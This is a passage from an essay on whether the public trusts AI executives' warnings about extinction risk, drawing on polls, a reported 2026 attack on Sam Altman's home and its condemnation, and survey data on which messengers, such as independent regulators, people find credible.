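The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different objection in late 2024, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. He reasoned that if talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies should promote it most keenly. He found that Musk was the only current leader of such a company who explicitly said that AI could threaten human existence. Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. According to a book Lovely cites, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he feared they would give lawmakers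 a bad impression of companies like Facebook.

Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei had begun to sound more cheerful as their companies grew, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. An employee at a leading AI company told him that the founders' fear was "usually" genuine. These observations are two years old, and both men have since returned to talking about danger and restraint. The comparison with other companies also has a weakness, because warnings might help a company that wants strict rules for less careful rivals but hurt one that sells chips or office software to everybody.

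AI companies did not invent the fear of extinction, though they plausibly profit from it sometimes. Even if they had done both, it wouldn't follow that the danger isn't real. Burglary is a real danger even though alarm companies profit from the fear of it.

No pollster seems to have published data on how many people think AI executives' warnings are marketing. People on both the left and the right hold this view, and Lovely notes that Ted Cruz and JD Vance have put forward versions of it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at most roughly 27 percent of Americans can have dismissed the warnings altogether, for this or any other reason.

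The same poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders. Since 73 percent worried about human survival, at least 47 percent must both distrust the leaders and have that worry. Distrusting AI leaders has evidently not stopped many people from fearing what they warn about. But the poll can't show how many others worry less because they distrust the leaders.

### The attack on Altman's home

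Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. According to Transformer, he had written online about the danger of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house and released them pending an investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

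PauseAI condemned the attack "and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and other people who work on AI safety quickly condemned it too. The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, over violent language. Soon after it hired him, recordings surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

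Outside these circles, many people on social media seemed delighted by the attack. Some joked about it, and one asked where to contribute to bail. Some posted under their full names, which is evidence of real anger, but a few comments can't show how many Americans agreed. The commenters had clearly stopped deferring to Altman, if they ever did, but approving of an attack on an executive isn't political engagement. It takes no effort, puts no pressure on legislators to pass a law on AI, and wouldn't change OpenAI's plans.

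Transformer argues that campaigners raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into political action. It points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such warnings reliably made people violent. It is plausible that an organised campaign gives angry people an alternative to violence, but one attack and one comparison can't establish this. People who strongly believe that a few executives are about to kill everyone may be more tempted by violence than people who blame weak laws, so campaigners have reason to be careful about how they criticise individuals.

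### Independent scientists and regulators

Instead of relying on executives' warnings, campaigners could ask the public to trust independent people. Lovely suggests listening to researchers such as Bengio, who understand the technology and have no commercial interest in exaggerating or minimising the risk. The US survey in which 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI suggests that the public would be receptive.

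UK Compass measured how favourably people viewed possible messengers on AI. The scores are the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one:

| Messenger | Net favourability |
|---|---|
| Independent regulators | +26 |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | −8 |
| AI technology companies | −24 |
| US AI technology companies | −33 |

Regulators scored higher than any other institution in the survey, 50 points above AI companies. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, scored much lower than regulators in general, probably because few people have heard of it. Fifty-four percent of respondents had no opinion of it. The institute also has no legal powers of its own and relies on companies' cooperation.

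People can view an institution favourably without finding it credible on AI. The police also scored near the top, but few people would ask them whether a frontier model is safe. Britain also has no independent AI regulator, so Britons were rating a kind of institution they like in other fields. Their opinion might change if a real regulator made mistakes or hired heavily from AI companies. Focus group participants were already suspicious of such ties. Rory, an NHS worker, said that Labour did have a position on AI, but that the industry had written it.

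Hardly anyone knows who the independent scientists are. UK Compass asked five focus groups to name a person they trusted on AI, and nobody could. One participant complained that "there's no Brian Cox for AI", referring to a physicist who presents popular television programmes. Bengio and Hinton are famous among researchers, but people who have never heard of them may not give their warnings much weight, despite their credentials.

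Some people who work on AI safety would rather not seek a mass audience. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he worries about explaining extinction risk to people without the background to contribute productively. He thinks the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replied that Congress will regulate AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law.

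Moving trust to independent experts wouldn't end deference either. A person who stops assuming that Altman has the danger under control may start assuming that a regulator does, and so still take no action. For now, Britons who want an independent AI regulator have a reason to campaign, because Parliament hasn't created one.
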